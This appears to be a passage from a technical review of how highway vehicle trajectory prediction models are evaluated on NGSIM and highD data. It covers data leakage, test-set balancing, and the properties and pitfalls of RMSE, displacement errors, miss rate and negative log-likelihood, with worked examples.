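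No split removes every form of leakage. The smoothing discussed in the previous section may put information about a vehicle's future into its history, and some models receive future positions directly as input.

### Road coordinates

Leakage also depends on how a model receives positions. Westny and colleagues warn that a model given coordinates fixed to the road may learn patterns specific to that place, and they suggest measuring positions from the target vehicle instead. Deo and Trivedi measure positions this way. Wang and colleagues include the absolute position along the road among their inputs, along with several relative measures, and Asamoah and colleagues include the lane number.

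Some local patterns are real, such as drivers slowing before an exit, and a model may legitimately use them on that road. Others are errors in the data. Coifman and Li found false peaks in speed at the fixed boundaries between NGSIM's cameras. A model that receives road positions could learn to predict these false accelerations, which would lower its test error whenever the training and test sets include the same road. This is easy to check by comparing a model's errors near the boundaries with and without road positions as input.

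### How large could the effect be?

To measure leakage directly, one can train the same model under a loose split and a strict one and compare the test errors. The highway studies above each report one split per dataset, so their results do not show how much the error depends on the split.

*Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) made this comparison for ships, using a month of radio position reports from Danish waters (3,146 vessels) and another from the US Gulf Coast (2,021 vessels). For two models that received absolute positions, letting the same ships appear in training and testing lowered the error one hour ahead by 23 to 30%. When one of these models was changed to use positions relative to the ship, the effect fell to 9% on the Danish data and 3% on the American. In a larger model with 57 million parameters, sharing ships lowered the error by 62 to 67% with absolute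 positions and by no more than 9% with relative positions. In a separate comparison, splitting by date changed the error by only 1 to 5%.

The ship study is only an analogy for highway traffic. Ships return to the same ports and channels many times in a month, so a model can learn the habits of a particular ferry, but it can't do the same for a car that crosses the highD site once, in about 15 seconds. However, windows from one car can be nearly identical, so a random split by window might leak more on a highway than at sea. The effects of coordinates and model size are the findings most likely to carry over. They suggest that leakage under a vehicle split is modest for a small model with target-centred coordinates, such as Deo and Trivedi's, and more of a concern for a large model that receives road positions.

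Raisi and Nazarzehi Had also point out that the traffic around a held-out ship can leak information however the data are split. Anything researchers calculate from the full dataset before dividing it can leak information too. Asamoah and colleagues avoid one such leak by scaling their input features with averages from the training set alone.

Moving from a vehicle split to a location split removes the leakage from shared vehicles, but it also introduces new roads, which may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to leakage. If the error rises by 20%, researchers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from each change. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had therefore test the two separately. With highway data, researchers could hold the road constant by comparing a vehicle split with a split by recording at a single site.

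### Choosing which cases to count

Lane changes are rare, so researchers who study them often select windows to make them more common. Westny and colleagues put the natural share of lane changes in their highway datasets at around 13%. This is higher than the 5% estimated earlier for random highD windows, possibly because their datasets include motorway entrances and exits. After they balance the cases, 51% of the highD training and test cases contain a lane change, 24% to the left and 28% to the right. The selection leaves about 130,000 cases from 110,000 vehicles, so it also removes most of the overlap between windows.

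Selection changes the RMSE even if the model stays the same. If a share $p$ of the cases are lane changes, the squared errors combine as

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = p\,\text{RMSE}_{\text{change}}^2 + (1-p)\,\text{RMSE}_{\text{keep}}^2.$$

Suppose model A's error at 5 seconds is 5.0 m in lane changes and 2.5 m otherwise, while model B's is 4.0 m in lane changes and 2.8 m otherwise.

| Share of lane changes | Model A | Model B |
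|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.68 m | 2.87 m |
| 13% | 2.95 m | 2.98 m |
| 51% | 3.98 m | 3.46 m |

Model A wins in ordinary traffic and model B wins on the balanced set, and neither result is wrong.

Chugh and colleagues balance their data by extracting equal numbers of each type of manoeuvre. This leaves 13,722 scenarios from highD (2,747 for testing) and 2,337 from NGSIM (471 for testing). When they retrained Deo and Trivedi's model on these data, its error at 5 seconds was 6.52 m on highD and 7.66 m on NGSIM. Song and colleagues, who did not balance their data, report 2.96 m and 4.37 m for the same model. The larger share of lane changes in the balanced data probably explains some of the gap. But the implementations and inputs also differ, and a model trained on 1,634 NGSIM scenarios has much less to learn from than one trained on most of the dataset.

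A test set of 471 cases is also small. If the standard deviation of the squared errors is twice their average, which is plausible when a few predictions are very wrong, the relative standard error of the RMSE is about $1/\sqrt{471}$, or 4.6%. That is 0.3 m for an RMSE of 6.3 m. The four best models in Chugh and colleagues' NGSIM comparison have RMSEs between 5.90 and 6.67 m, so their order is uncertain. Because all the models were tested on the same 471 cases, a paired comparison could distinguish them better. Chugh and colleagues consider their NGSIM results less statistically significant than those on highD.

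Other selection rules make the cases easier or harder in less obvious ways. Asamoah and colleagues take lane-change scenes every half second and lane-keeping scenes every 3 seconds, which raises the share of lane changes in their highD test set to 63%. One lane change can therefore supply several scenes, and they count each appearance of a vehicle as a separate test case. They remove scenes in which the lane change starts during the history, which makes the test harder because the model's input never includes the start of the manoeuvre. But they take lane-keeping scenes only from stretches at least 5 seconds away from any lane change, which leaves out much of the ambiguous driving just before and after one. Wang and colleagues keep only groups of five vehicles that stay in order in one lane, and only if the leader's speed varies more than usual for that recording. Their errors measure how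 well a model predicts car-following in uneven traffic, and have little bearing on lane changes.

Chugh and colleagues balance their data to stop the model from favouring lane-keeping. That is a good reason to balance the training set, but it does not require a balanced test set. Training on balanced data also makes the model overestimate the probability of lane changes in ordinary traffic. Suppose half the training cases are lane changes, and the model assigns an 80% probability to a lane change when a car drifts slightly to the left. In traffic where only 5% of cases are lane changes, the same drift should give a probability of about 17%. A planner that relied on the model's estimate would brake for many cars that were staying in their lane. A balanced test set would not reveal this error, because lane changes are as common there as they were in training.

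Shi and colleagues balance only the small batches of highD data used to train part of their model, and leave the test set as it is. Their results show why an overall score on natural traffic is not enough either. Their model is right in 99.2% of cases when predicting lane changes up to 3 seconds ahead on highD, but its F1 score is only 0.83 for changes to the left and 0.84 for changes to the right. The F1 score combines the share of predicted lane changes that happen and the share of actual lane changes that the model predicts. For trajectories, if researchers report the RMSE separately for lane-keeping and lane changes, with the number of cases of each, readers can calculate the overall error for any mixture of the two.

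## How is RMSE computed, and what does it reward?

To calculate the RMSE at one moment, such as 5 seconds into the horizon, researchers measure the distance between the predicted and recorded positions in each test window. They square the distances, average the squares over all windows and take the square root:

$$\text{RMSE}(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(\hat{x}_i(t)-x_i(t))^2+(\hat{y}_i(t)-y_i(t))^2\right]}$$

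Here $N$ is the number of windows, $x_i(t)$ and $y_i(t)$ are the target vehicle's recorded positions along and across the road in window $i$, and hats mark the predicted positions. The table shows the calculation for a test with four windows.

| Target | Error along the road | Error across the road | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m² |
| Car B | −2.0 m | 0.0 m | 2.0 m | 4.0 m² |
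| Car C | 1.5 m | 3.6 m | 3.9 m | 15.2 m² |
| Car D | −6.0 m | 0.0 m | 6.0 m | 36.0 m² |

The squares add up to 56.2 m² and average 14.05 m², so the RMSE is 3.75 m. The mean distance is only 3.2 m. The two are linked by a simple identity:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{mean distance})^2 + (\text{standard deviation of the distances})^2$$

The RMSE therefore equals the mean distance if all the distances are the same, and otherwise exceeds it.

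### One set of predictions, several numbers

The same predictions can yield very different figures, depending on how researchers average over time. They can report the RMSE at each second, pool the squared errors from the whole horizon before taking the root, or average the five per-second RMSEs. Two other metrics average the unsquared distance between predicted and true positions. The final displacement error (FDE) is the mean distance at the end of the horizon, and the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all time steps.

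The next table shows these measures for the constant-velocity baseline that Mercat and colleagues tested on NGSIM. They published the first two values, and the other three follow from their results at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| RMSE at 5 seconds | 6.70 m |
| FDE | 4.99 m |
| RMSE pooled over the five seconds | 4.04 m |
| Mean of the five RMSEs | 3.44 m |
| ADE over the five seconds | 2.50 m |

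Using all 25 time steps would lower the last three values somewhat, because it would bring in more of the small early errors.

The size of an improvement also depends on the measure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and colleagues compared two versions of their model on highD, one with an added layer that keeps its paths physically possible. The layer lowered the ADE by 51%, the FDE by 34%, the RMSE at 1 second by 79% and the RMSE at 5 seconds by 32%. The 79% reduction was only 0.38 m, from 0.48 to 0.10 m, while the 32% reduction was about 1 m.

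Papers also differ in what they call these metrics. Mercat and colleagues use FDE for the mean distance at any chosen moment, while *On-Demand Trajectory Predictions for Interaction Aware Highway Driving* (2019) calls the same kind of quantity ADE. By the identity above, the ADE can never exceed the RMSE, so only the size of the gap between them is informative. The 2019 paper, however, suggests that an ADE below the RMSE in itself indicates something about a method's extreme predictions.

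Zhao and colleagues use the mean of the per-second RMSEs for their main comparison. *MSTF* (2024), which tests a model on highD, gives a formula that pools all cases and time steps. Either method is legitimate if every model in the comparison is scored the same way. *Goal-based Neural Physics Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Model* defines RMSE across all time steps but lists its results alongside other models' per-second values.

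Its figures also show a second difference. At 1 second on NGSIM, it lists an ADE of 0.34 m and an RMSE of 0.27 m, but the RMSE cannot be smaller than the ADE if both use the full distance. *AI2-Active Safety* (2025), a paper on collision warning, has the same inconsistency, with an ADE of 0.74 m and an RMSE of 0.65 m for one version of its model. A likely explanation is that the software averaged the squared errors over the two coordinates as well as over the cases, which a standard mean-squared-error function does by default. This divides the RMSE by $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the two RMSE values by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.38 and 0.92 m, both above the corresponding ADE.

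Pooling over time and averaging over coordinates can together make a weak model look strong. Pooling would reduce the constant-velocity baseline's error from 6.70 m to 4.04 m, and averaging over coordinates would reduce it further to $4.04/\sqrt{2} = 2.86$ m. In a table of per-second results, the baseline would appear to beat the 4.37 m that Deo and Trivedi report for their neural network at 5 seconds.

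### Misprints, batches and feet

Some published RMSE formulas cannot be the ones the researchers used. *Vehicle trajectory prediction in top-view image sequences based on deep learning method* (Salahshoori nejad, Heravi and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that has no sum over test cases and divides the squared error by "the number of regions in the image". The model cuts each image into 39 regions, so a 6-metre miss would count as 0.96 m. This is probably a slip in the write-up. If the formula had been used as printed, the reported error of 1.91 m at 5 seconds on highD would correspond to misses of about 12 m, far worse than the constant-velocity baseline even on NGSIM. A reader who wants to reproduce the result still has to guess which formula was used.

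The formula in *SemAgent* (2025), a study using US-101, averages over a single vehicle's time steps and does not specify how to combine vehicles. Altché and de La Fortelle calculated an RMSE for each test vehicle and reported averages. If two vehicles with equally many time steps have RMSEs of 1 m and 7 m, the average is 4 m, whereas pooling their squared errors before taking the root gives 5 m. Averaging by vehicle does remove the extra weight that pooling gives to slow vehicles.

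A similar problem can arise from batches, the groups of windows that a computer processes together. *Lifelong Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Framework Based on Generative Replay* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines the RMSE over one batch and gives no rule for combining batches. If software takes the root for each batch and then averages the roots, the result is too low. At the extreme of one window per batch, the result is the mean distance, and the baseline's 6.70 m becomes 4.99 m. With 128 randomly mixed windows per batch, the reduction would be under half a percent if the standard deviation of the squared errors is twice their average. It would be larger if each batch contained many overlapping windows from the same few vehicles, as happens when software reads the test set in order. Averaging the squared errors over the whole test set and taking the root once avoids the problem.

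Units can also cause confusion, because NGSIM gives positions in feet and highD in metres. An error of 6.70 m is 22 feet. Failing to convert a whole table would probably be noticed, but a single figure without a unit can mislead. *Deep Learning for Vision-based Prediction* (2020), a survey that covers pedestrians as well as vehicles, cites more than a dozen trajectory papers that give no unit for their errors. It also reports that one paper names one measure but gives the formula for another.

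### The effect of squaring

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. In the four-car example, car D accounts for 47% of the total distance but 64% of the total squared distance.

For the constant-velocity baseline at 5 seconds, the identity gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6.70^2 - 4.99^2} = 4.5$ m, almost as large as the mean distance. Many windows must therefore have errors well below 5 m, and some far above it. The RMSE is 34% higher than the mean distance. If the errors lay entirely along the road and followed a bell curve, the RMSE would be only 25% higher, so very large misses are more common than a bell curve would suggest. At 1 second, the RMSE is 63% higher than the mean distance (0.75 m against 0.46 m), perhaps partly because of jumps in NGSIM's recorded positions.

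An RMSE does not reveal how the errors are distributed. Suppose predictor A misses by exactly 3 m in each of 100 windows. Predictor B misses by 1 m in 98 windows and by 20 m in the other two. Their RMSEs are

$$\sqrt{\frac{100 \times 3^2}{100}} = 3.0 \text{ m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{98 \times 1^2 + 2 \times 20^2}{100}} = 3.0 \text{ m}.$$

B's mean distance is 1.4 m, less than half of A's. A constant-velocity prediction would miss by 20 m if the target braked at a moderate 1.6 m/s² for the full 5 seconds. If all these errors are along the road, a planner that keeps a few metres in reserve could cope with A. It would do better with B most of the time, but its reserve could be too small in two cases out of a hundred.

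The extra weight on large errors also affects which improvements lower RMSE the most. If B's developers reduced the two large misses from 20 to 15 m, its RMSE would fall to 2.3 m. If they made the other 98 predictions perfect instead, it would fall only to 2.8 m. Prioritizing the large misses is reasonable when they occur because cars brake hard. When they come from tracking errors in the recording, RMSE rewards the developers for fitting mistakes in the data.

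### Why RMSE rewards the average future

A given history $X$ can lead to many futures. Let $Y$ be the target's position at one future moment, and let $\mu = E[Y \mid X]$ be the average of all the positions that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. This is the conditional mean. For any prediction $c$, writing $Y - c$ as $(Y-\mu) + (\mu - c)$ and squaring gives

$$E\big[|Y-c|^2 \mid X\big] = E\big[|Y-\mu|^2 \mid X\big] + 2(\mu-c)\cdot E[Y-\mu \mid X] + |\mu-c|^2.$$

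The middle term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The first term is the spread of the possible futures, which does not depend on $c$. That leaves $|\mu-c|^2$, which is smallest when $c = \mu$. This holds for every history and every time step, so the predictor with the lowest expected squared error outputs the conditional mean. The same predictor minimizes RMSE, because taking the square root does not change the order of the errors.

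Statisticians have worked out what many other error measures reward, for example in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) gives the two best-known cases: squared error rewards predicting the mean, and absolute error rewards predicting the median. The mean and median usually differ when the distribution is skewed.

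Lane changes show what this means on a highway. Suppose the lanes are 3.7 m apart and, given its history, a target has a 10% chance of being in the next lane after 5 seconds. Otherwise it stays in the middle of its own lane. If the predictor never predicts a lane change, its lateral RMSE (counting only errors across the road) is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0^2 + 0.1 \times 3.7^2} = 1.17 \text{ m}.$$

The conditional mean is $0.1 \times 3.7 = 0.37$ m towards the next lane, and predicting that point lowers the RMSE to

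$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.37^2 + 0.1 \times 3.33^2} = 1.11 \text{ m}.$$

No prediction based on the same information can do better, but no driver in this example ends up at the predicted position. The table adds two more strategies and a second case with a 50% chance of a lane change.

| Prediction | RMSE, 10% chance | RMSE, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays in lane | 1.17 m | 2.62 m |
| Always changes lane | 3.51 m | 2.62 m |
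| Conditional mean | 1.11 m | 1.85 m |
| One future drawn at random with the right probabilities | 1.57 m | 2.62 m |

With a 10% chance of a lane change, the compromise lowers RMSE by only 5% compared with predicting that the car stays in lane, and its 0.37 m offset is well inside the lane. With a 50% chance, it lowers RMSE by 29%, and the best-scoring position is exactly on the lane marking. A predictor that samples realistic futures with the correct probabilities never places a car between lanes, but its RMSE is 41% above the best possible in both cases.

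If absolute error replaced squared error, the in-between point would no longer score better than staying in lane in the 10% case, because its mean error is 0.67 m, compared with 0.37 m for staying in lane. But absolute error would still favour a predictor that never predicts a lane change. Under any measure that accepts only one position, the prediction has to leave out either staying in lane or changing lanes.

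Deo and Trivedi recognised the problem when they chose RMSE. In their example, a driver who wants to overtake a slower vehicle may accelerate into either the left or the right lane. Averaging these two futures gives a car that accelerates in its current lane, towards the slower vehicle. Their results are consistent with an incentive to predict the average. At 5 seconds, the version of their network that predicts several manoeuvres has an RMSE of 4.52 m, against 4.37 m for the version that makes a single prediction, although the multi-manoeuvre version gives the recorded futures a higher probability. They suggest that part of the difference may come from choosing the wrong manoeuvre.

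The usual highway test makes this worse because it takes the most probable path from a model with several predictions, then applies a score that favours the average path. Developers could lower the expected RMSE by submitting the probability-weighted average of all the model's paths, provided the probabilities are about right, but this would not help a planner. The paper on armed conflict recommends that whoever sets a forecasting task should either announce the scoring rule or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean, and choose scores that match it.

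### Where RMSE works well

In steady traffic, the mean of a car's possible future positions is usually a sensible prediction. If a car is following another at a constant distance and has no reason to change lane, its possible positions in 5 seconds form a single cluster, with the mean near the middle. Most NGSIM and highD windows contain no lane change, so it is fair to ask a predictor for a single best guess in these cases. Squaring the errors also makes practical sense because an error of 20 m is often more than twice as serious as one of 10 m.

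RMSE is easy to reproduce when researchers state the formula and share their data processing. Mercat and colleagues prepared their data with Deo and Trivedi's code, and their constant-velocity RMSE was within 0.03 m of Deo and Trivedi's at each of the five seconds predicted. But the two teams' likelihood scores were far apart, and Mercat and colleagues could not tell how Deo and Trivedi had calculated theirs or whether they had used feet or metres.

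Unlike medians, squared errors can also be added up across groups of windows, such as lane-keeping and lane changes. For the same reason, a squared error can be split into longitudinal and lateral parts.

### Errors along the road and across it

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance is the sum of the squared errors in the two directions. This carries over to the averages:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{RMSE}_{\text{along}}^2 + \text{RMSE}_{\text{across}}^2$$

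Researchers can therefore report both parts without losing the total. Altché and de La Fortelle report them separately for US-101, although their longitudinal results are for speed, not position. The table shows the results for the average of their four best networks.

| Time ahead | Error in position across the road | Error in speed along the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.17 m | 0.64 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.25 m | 0.81 m/s |
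| 4 s | 0.40 m | 1.18 m/s |
| 6 s | 0.46 m | 1.63 m/s |
| 10 s | 0.65 m | 2.48 m/s |

Errors in speed accumulate into errors in position. If each prediction were consistently too fast or consistently too slow, the longitudinal error (along the road) would reach about 3 m after 4 seconds. The lateral error (across the road) is 0.40 m, which would be just 2% of the total squared error. In practice, some of the speed errors cancel out. But even if the longitudinal error were only 1.5 m, the lateral error would account for no more than 7% of the total.

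Longitudinal errors dominate RMSE because a vehicle's position can vary much more along the road than across it. A driver who decelerates at 1 m/s² for 5 seconds ends up 12.5 m behind the constant-velocity prediction. A lane change moves a car sideways by about 3.7 m, and few windows contain one. When Mercat and colleagues extended their baseline to predict six possible paths, they got the best results by varying speed but not direction.

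For a planner, however, a metre across the road can matter more than a metre along it. Predicting a car's position 2 m too far forward changes a 30 m gap to 28 or 32 m, while predicting it 2 m too far to the side puts the car in a different lane, since the lane marking is only 1.85 m from the middle of the lane. Longitudinal errors can be dangerous too, especially when the vehicle ahead brakes, but they have to be considerably larger to distort the planner's input as much.

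This difference barely affects the total RMSE. In traffic where 10% of windows contain a lane change, a predictor that has a longitudinal error of 4 m and never predicts lane changes has a total RMSE of $\sqrt{4^2 + 1.17^2} = 4.17$ m. Predicting every lane change perfectly would reduce this to 4.00 m, a 4% improvement. Zhao and colleagues' model beat the previous best on NGSIM by about the same margin. A developer could get the same improvement by predicting speeds slightly better while still missing every lane change.

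When Altché and de La Fortelle gave their network the target's type (motorcycle, car or lorry), its speed error at 4 seconds fell from 1.49 to 1.25 m/s, but its lateral error rose from 0.40 to 0.48 m. If the speed errors accumulate without cancelling, the total position error would fall from about 3.7 to 3.2 m. The version with the vehicle type would then rank higher by total RMSE, even though it is worse at predicting lateral position.

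Even a separate lateral RMSE can be low when a predictor fails at lane changes. A lateral RMSE of 0.40 m is about a tenth of a lane, but a predictor that was exactly right in 98.8% of cases and a full lane out in the other 1.2% would have the same RMSE. When predicting 10 seconds ahead, Altché and de La Fortelle's network detected changes in lateral position 8 or 9 seconds late in the worst cases. By then, the target vehicle could already have finished changing lane.

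## What do other error measures add?

RMSE scores one predicted position per window. Many predictors output several paths, each with a probability and a spread of possible positions around it. Other measures use this information, but developers can improve their scores on each of them without making the predictions more useful to a planner.

### Scoring several paths

The miss rate is the share of windows in which no predicted path ends within a set distance, usually 2 m, of the recorded end position. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance between the recorded end position and the closest predicted one, averaged over all windows. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) uses the path with the smallest mean distance over the whole horizon. A probability-weighted error weights every path's error by its predicted probability.

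In the earlier example, the target has a 10% chance of being in the next lane, 3.7 m away, after 5 seconds, and otherwise stays in the middle of its own lane. The table compares three predictions for this target, counting only lateral errors.

| Prediction | RMSE, most probable path | RMSE, probability-weighted | RMSE, closest path | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane (100%) | 1.17 m | 1.17 m | 1.17 m | 10% |
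| Stays (90%) or changes (10%) | 1.17 m | 1.57 m | 0 m | 0% |
| Stays (10%) or changes (90%) | 3.51 m | 3.35 m | 0 m | 0% |

The 90/10 prediction is exactly right, but its probability-weighted RMSE is worse than that of the prediction with no lane change. Whichever way the car goes, the predicted path it didn't take adds to the error. Mercat and colleagues call this kind of error "overly pessimistic" for that reason. Like ordinary RMSE, it favours the average future, because it is lowest when all the predicted paths coincide with that average.

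Both two-path predictions get a perfect closest-path RMSE and miss rate, even the one with the probabilities reversed. These measures use the recorded future to choose which path to score, and that record isn't available to a car on the road. A planner that used the reversed probabilities would brake for all of these cars, although nine in ten were staying in their lane. Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Social-Implicit* that these best-of-several scores, the most widely used in trajectory prediction, do not assess the full set of predicted paths.

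Best-of-several scores also depend on how many paths the model may produce, because an extra path can lower the error but never raise it. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, a highD study from October 2026, reports that the better of two models has a final error of 1.49 m for its average path but only 0.33 m for the closest of 80 sampled paths. The miss rate with 80 paths is 1%, so a better model could barely improve on it.

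One problem with the 2 m threshold is that a 20 m error counts the same as a 2.1 m error, so the miss rate favors predictors that are usually close, even if they are occasionally far off. Of the two earlier predictors with an RMSE of 3 m, the one that was 3 m off in every window has a miss rate of 100%, while the one that was 1 m off in 98 windows and 20 m off in two has a miss rate of 2%. The threshold is also strict along the road but lenient across it. A prediction in the middle of the lane counts as a hit even if the car is on the lane marking, 1.85 m away.

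### Six guesses at constant velocity

Mercat and colleagues showed how much a model can gain by making more guesses. They began with a single constant-velocity prediction, because papers that used this baseline seldom explained how they had built it. Theirs is a Kalman filter, which estimates a vehicle's position and velocity and the uncertainty of both. It treats any acceleration as random noise. At each of the 15 positions in the history, the filter predicts the vehicle's position, compares it with the recorded one and corrects its estimate. It then predicts 25 steps into the future without corrections, and its uncertainty grows at every step. The researchers fitted the noise levels to the training data.

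The six paths come from multiplying the vehicle's estimated speed by six factors, chosen to represent a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. All six paths keep the vehicle's direction, so none starts a lane change.

In *Multi-Head Attention for Multi-Modal Joint Vehicle Motion Forecasting*, Mercat, Gilles and colleagues (2019) tested two learned models on the same NGSIM data. They retrained Deo and Trivedi's network, which has six manoeuvres, and compared it with their own attention model, which also outputs six possible positions at each step but has no named manoeuvres. The table shows the results at 5 seconds, including the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which the next part explains.

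| | One constant-velocity path | Six constant-velocity paths | Six manoeuvres | Attention model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, most probable path | 6.70 m | 7.15 m | 4.64 m | 3.98 m |
| Mean distance, most probable path | 4.99 m | 5.14 m | 3.39 m | 2.90 m |
| Miss rate | 71% | 30% | 44% | 23% |
| NLL | 4.44 | 5.39 | 3.08 | 2.64 |

Six constant-velocity guesses have a lower miss rate than a neural network that receives the tracks of all the neighbouring vehicles, but they do much worse on every other measure in the table.

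The miss rate is low because the six paths together cover an unbroken stretch of lane about 19 m long. The six factors that best represent this bell curve give speeds about 3, 10 and 19% above and below the estimated speed. A car at NGSIM's average speed travels about 40 m in 5 seconds, so the paths end roughly 1.3, 4.0 and 7.6 m on either side of the constant-speed position, and each counts as a hit within 2 m.

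Deo and Trivedi's manoeuvres cover much less of the lane. Four of the six are lane changes, which leaves two paths for a car that stays in its lane, one for normal driving and one for braking. Deo and Trivedi count a car as braking if its average speed over the horizon is below 80% of its current speed. Two paths can cover at most 8 m of lane. Only about 5% of NGSIM windows contain a lane change, so four of the model's six paths are usually for lane changes that do not happen.

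Mercat and colleagues consider the result a strong argument against manoeuvres defined by hand. It is a good argument if the aim is a low miss rate on NGSIM, where the main uncertainty is how fast a car will go. But in the example with the car closing on a slow lorry, the planner needs a prediction of whether the car will pull out, and none of the six constant-velocity paths includes this until the car is already moving sideways. This barely raises their miss rate because so few windows contain a lane change.

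The result also shows that most of the improvement behind the attention model's 23% came from making more guesses. Going from one guess to six cut the miss rate by 41 percentage points without any learning about how drivers interact, and the neural network cut it by only 7 more. Comparing a six-path model with a single constant-velocity path therefore attributes both gains to the model. Extra guesses also lower minimum errors. If researchers choose the constant-velocity path that ends closest to the recorded position, its RMSE is 4.18 m, lower than the 4.37 m of Deo and Trivedi's single-prediction network.

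### Negative log-likelihood

NLL measures how much probability density a model gave to the position where the vehicle actually went. It is the natural logarithm of that density with the sign reversed, so lower is better. If the model predicts a bell curve with standard deviations $\sigma_x$ along the road and $\sigma_y$ across it, and the errors in the two directions are uncorrelated, then

$$\text{NLL} = \ln(2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y) + \frac{d_x^2}{2\sigma_x^2} + \frac{d_y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}$$

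where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the errors. The first term penalises vague predictions, and the other two penalise errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty. The next table shows the trade-off for a car with no error across the road and a $\sigma_y$ of 0.5 m.

| Stated uncertainty along the road ($\sigma_x$) | No error | 3 m error | 6 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.14 | 5.64 | 19.14 |
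| 3 m | 2.24 | 2.74 | 4.24 |
| 10 m | 3.45 | 3.49 | 3.63 |

A model gets its best negative log-likelihood (NLL) when its stated uncertainty is about as large as its actual errors. For a model that predicts several paths, NLL weights each path's density by that path's probability and adds the results before taking the logarithm. NLL can therefore detect the reversed probabilities that the closest-path error missed. In the lane-change example, reversing them raises the average NLL by 1.76, provided the two bell curves barely overlap.

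A few confident mistakes can dominate the average, as the 19.14 in the table suggests. Vehicles that are easy to predict can also pull the average down. If a car is standing in a queue and its recorded position does not change, a model can lower its NLL without limit by predicting ever smaller standard deviations. Reducing both standard deviations from 10 cm to 1 cm lowers the NLL for that window by 4.6. If a tenth of the windows were like this, the overall average would fall by 0.46, although locating a stationary car to the centimetre is of no use to a planner. *Multi-Head Attention* prevents this by setting a minimum of 10 cm for every standard deviation.

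NLL values from different papers are hard to compare because density is measured per unit of area, so it changes with the unit of length. A metre is 3.28 feet, so a model scored in feet has an NLL that is $2\ln 3.28 = 2.38$ higher than the same model scored in metres. This probably explains why two papers report different NLLs for Deo and Trivedi's network on NGSIM. Zhao and colleagues list values from 1.96 at 1 second to 5.48 at 5 seconds, while *Multi-Head Attention* reports −0.41 to 3.08. The gap is between 2.37 and 2.40 at all five prediction horizons, almost exactly the effect of using feet. The RMSEs in the two papers differ by at most 0.11 m.

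Papers can also use different formulas for NLL, which may explain why Mercat and colleagues report much lower constant-velocity NLLs than Deo and Trivedi do, even though their RMSEs nearly match.

| Constant-velocity NLL | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deo and Trivedi | 3.72 | 5.37 | 6.40 | 7.16 | 7.76 |
| Mercat and colleagues | 0.80 | 2.30 | 3.21 | 3.89 | 4.44 |

Taken at face value, the NLL gap means that Mercat and colleagues' model gave the recorded positions a typical probability density 19 times higher at 1 second and 28 times higher at 5 seconds. Mercat and colleagues think it more likely that Deo and Trivedi calculated NLL differently. They also describe the gap as three orders of magnitude, but NLL uses natural logarithms, so a gap of 3 is a factor of about 20.

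That may be only part of the explanation. Mercat and colleagues also retrained Deo and Trivedi's simplest LSTM, which uses only the target's own track, and scored it with their own formula. Its NLL was about 1.2 below the published value at every second. If the same offset applied to the constant-velocity model, it would account for less than half of the gap, and the rest could come from the better-fitted noise levels. However, an error in the formula might not affect every model equally.

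Whatever the cause, the stronger baseline reduces the learned models' apparent advantage. In Deo and Trivedi's table, the NLL of their manoeuvre network at 5 seconds is 3.54 lower than that of the constant-velocity model, which means the network typically assigns about 34 times as much probability density to the vehicle's true position. In *Multi-Head Attention*, which scores both models with the same formula, the difference is 1.38, or a factor of about 4.

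### When the measures disagree

Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, since a constant offset affects every model equally. In Deo and Trivedi's paper, the version of their network with the lower RMSE has the higher (worse) NLL.

| | RMSE at 1 s | RMSE at 5 s | NLL at 1 s | NLL at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 0.61 m | 4.37 m | 0.89 | 4.51 |
| Six manoeuvres | 0.62 m | 4.52 m | 0.58 | 4.22 |

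The same reversal occurs at 2, 3 and 4 seconds. At 5 seconds, the manoeuvre version has a 3% higher RMSE, but the typical probability density it assigns to the recorded position is about a third higher.

Deo and Trivedi illustrate the difference with three successive moments in a lane change. The single-prediction version outputs one broad bell curve between the two lanes. The manoeuvre version outputs a peak in each lane, and the peak for the lane change grows as the car moves over. The two peaks are more useful to a planner because they show where the car might be and how likely each position is. A developer who compared the two versions only by RMSE would still choose the single-prediction version.

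Explaining a good RMSE sometimes requires a second measure. The attention model's RMSE of 3.98 m at 5 seconds is worse than the 3.16 m published for GRIP, an earlier model that predicts a single path without estimating its uncertainty. *Multi-Head Attention* suggests that GRIP may be averaging several possible futures, or that the attention model may be giving its best path too low a probability. The researchers propose comparing how often GRIP's path and the attention model's most probable path miss by more than 2 m. This would be a fair test because each model would be judged on one path, but they did not have GRIP's miss rate.

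### Does the stated uncertainty match the errors?

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it gives each of 100 cars a 20% chance of changing lane, about 20 should do so. If it draws a region around each predicted position and gives the car a 95% chance of being inside, about 95 of the 100 cars should end up inside their regions.

Suppose a predictor outputs a standard deviation of 2 m for its error along the road, and a planner allows for errors of up to 4 m in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve and the predicted standard deviation is right, the allowance is enough in 95% of cases. If the true standard deviation is 4 m, it is enough in only 68%. RMSE can't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the predicted uncertainty. The model's overconfidence would raise its NLL, but inaccurate positions could raise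 it too.

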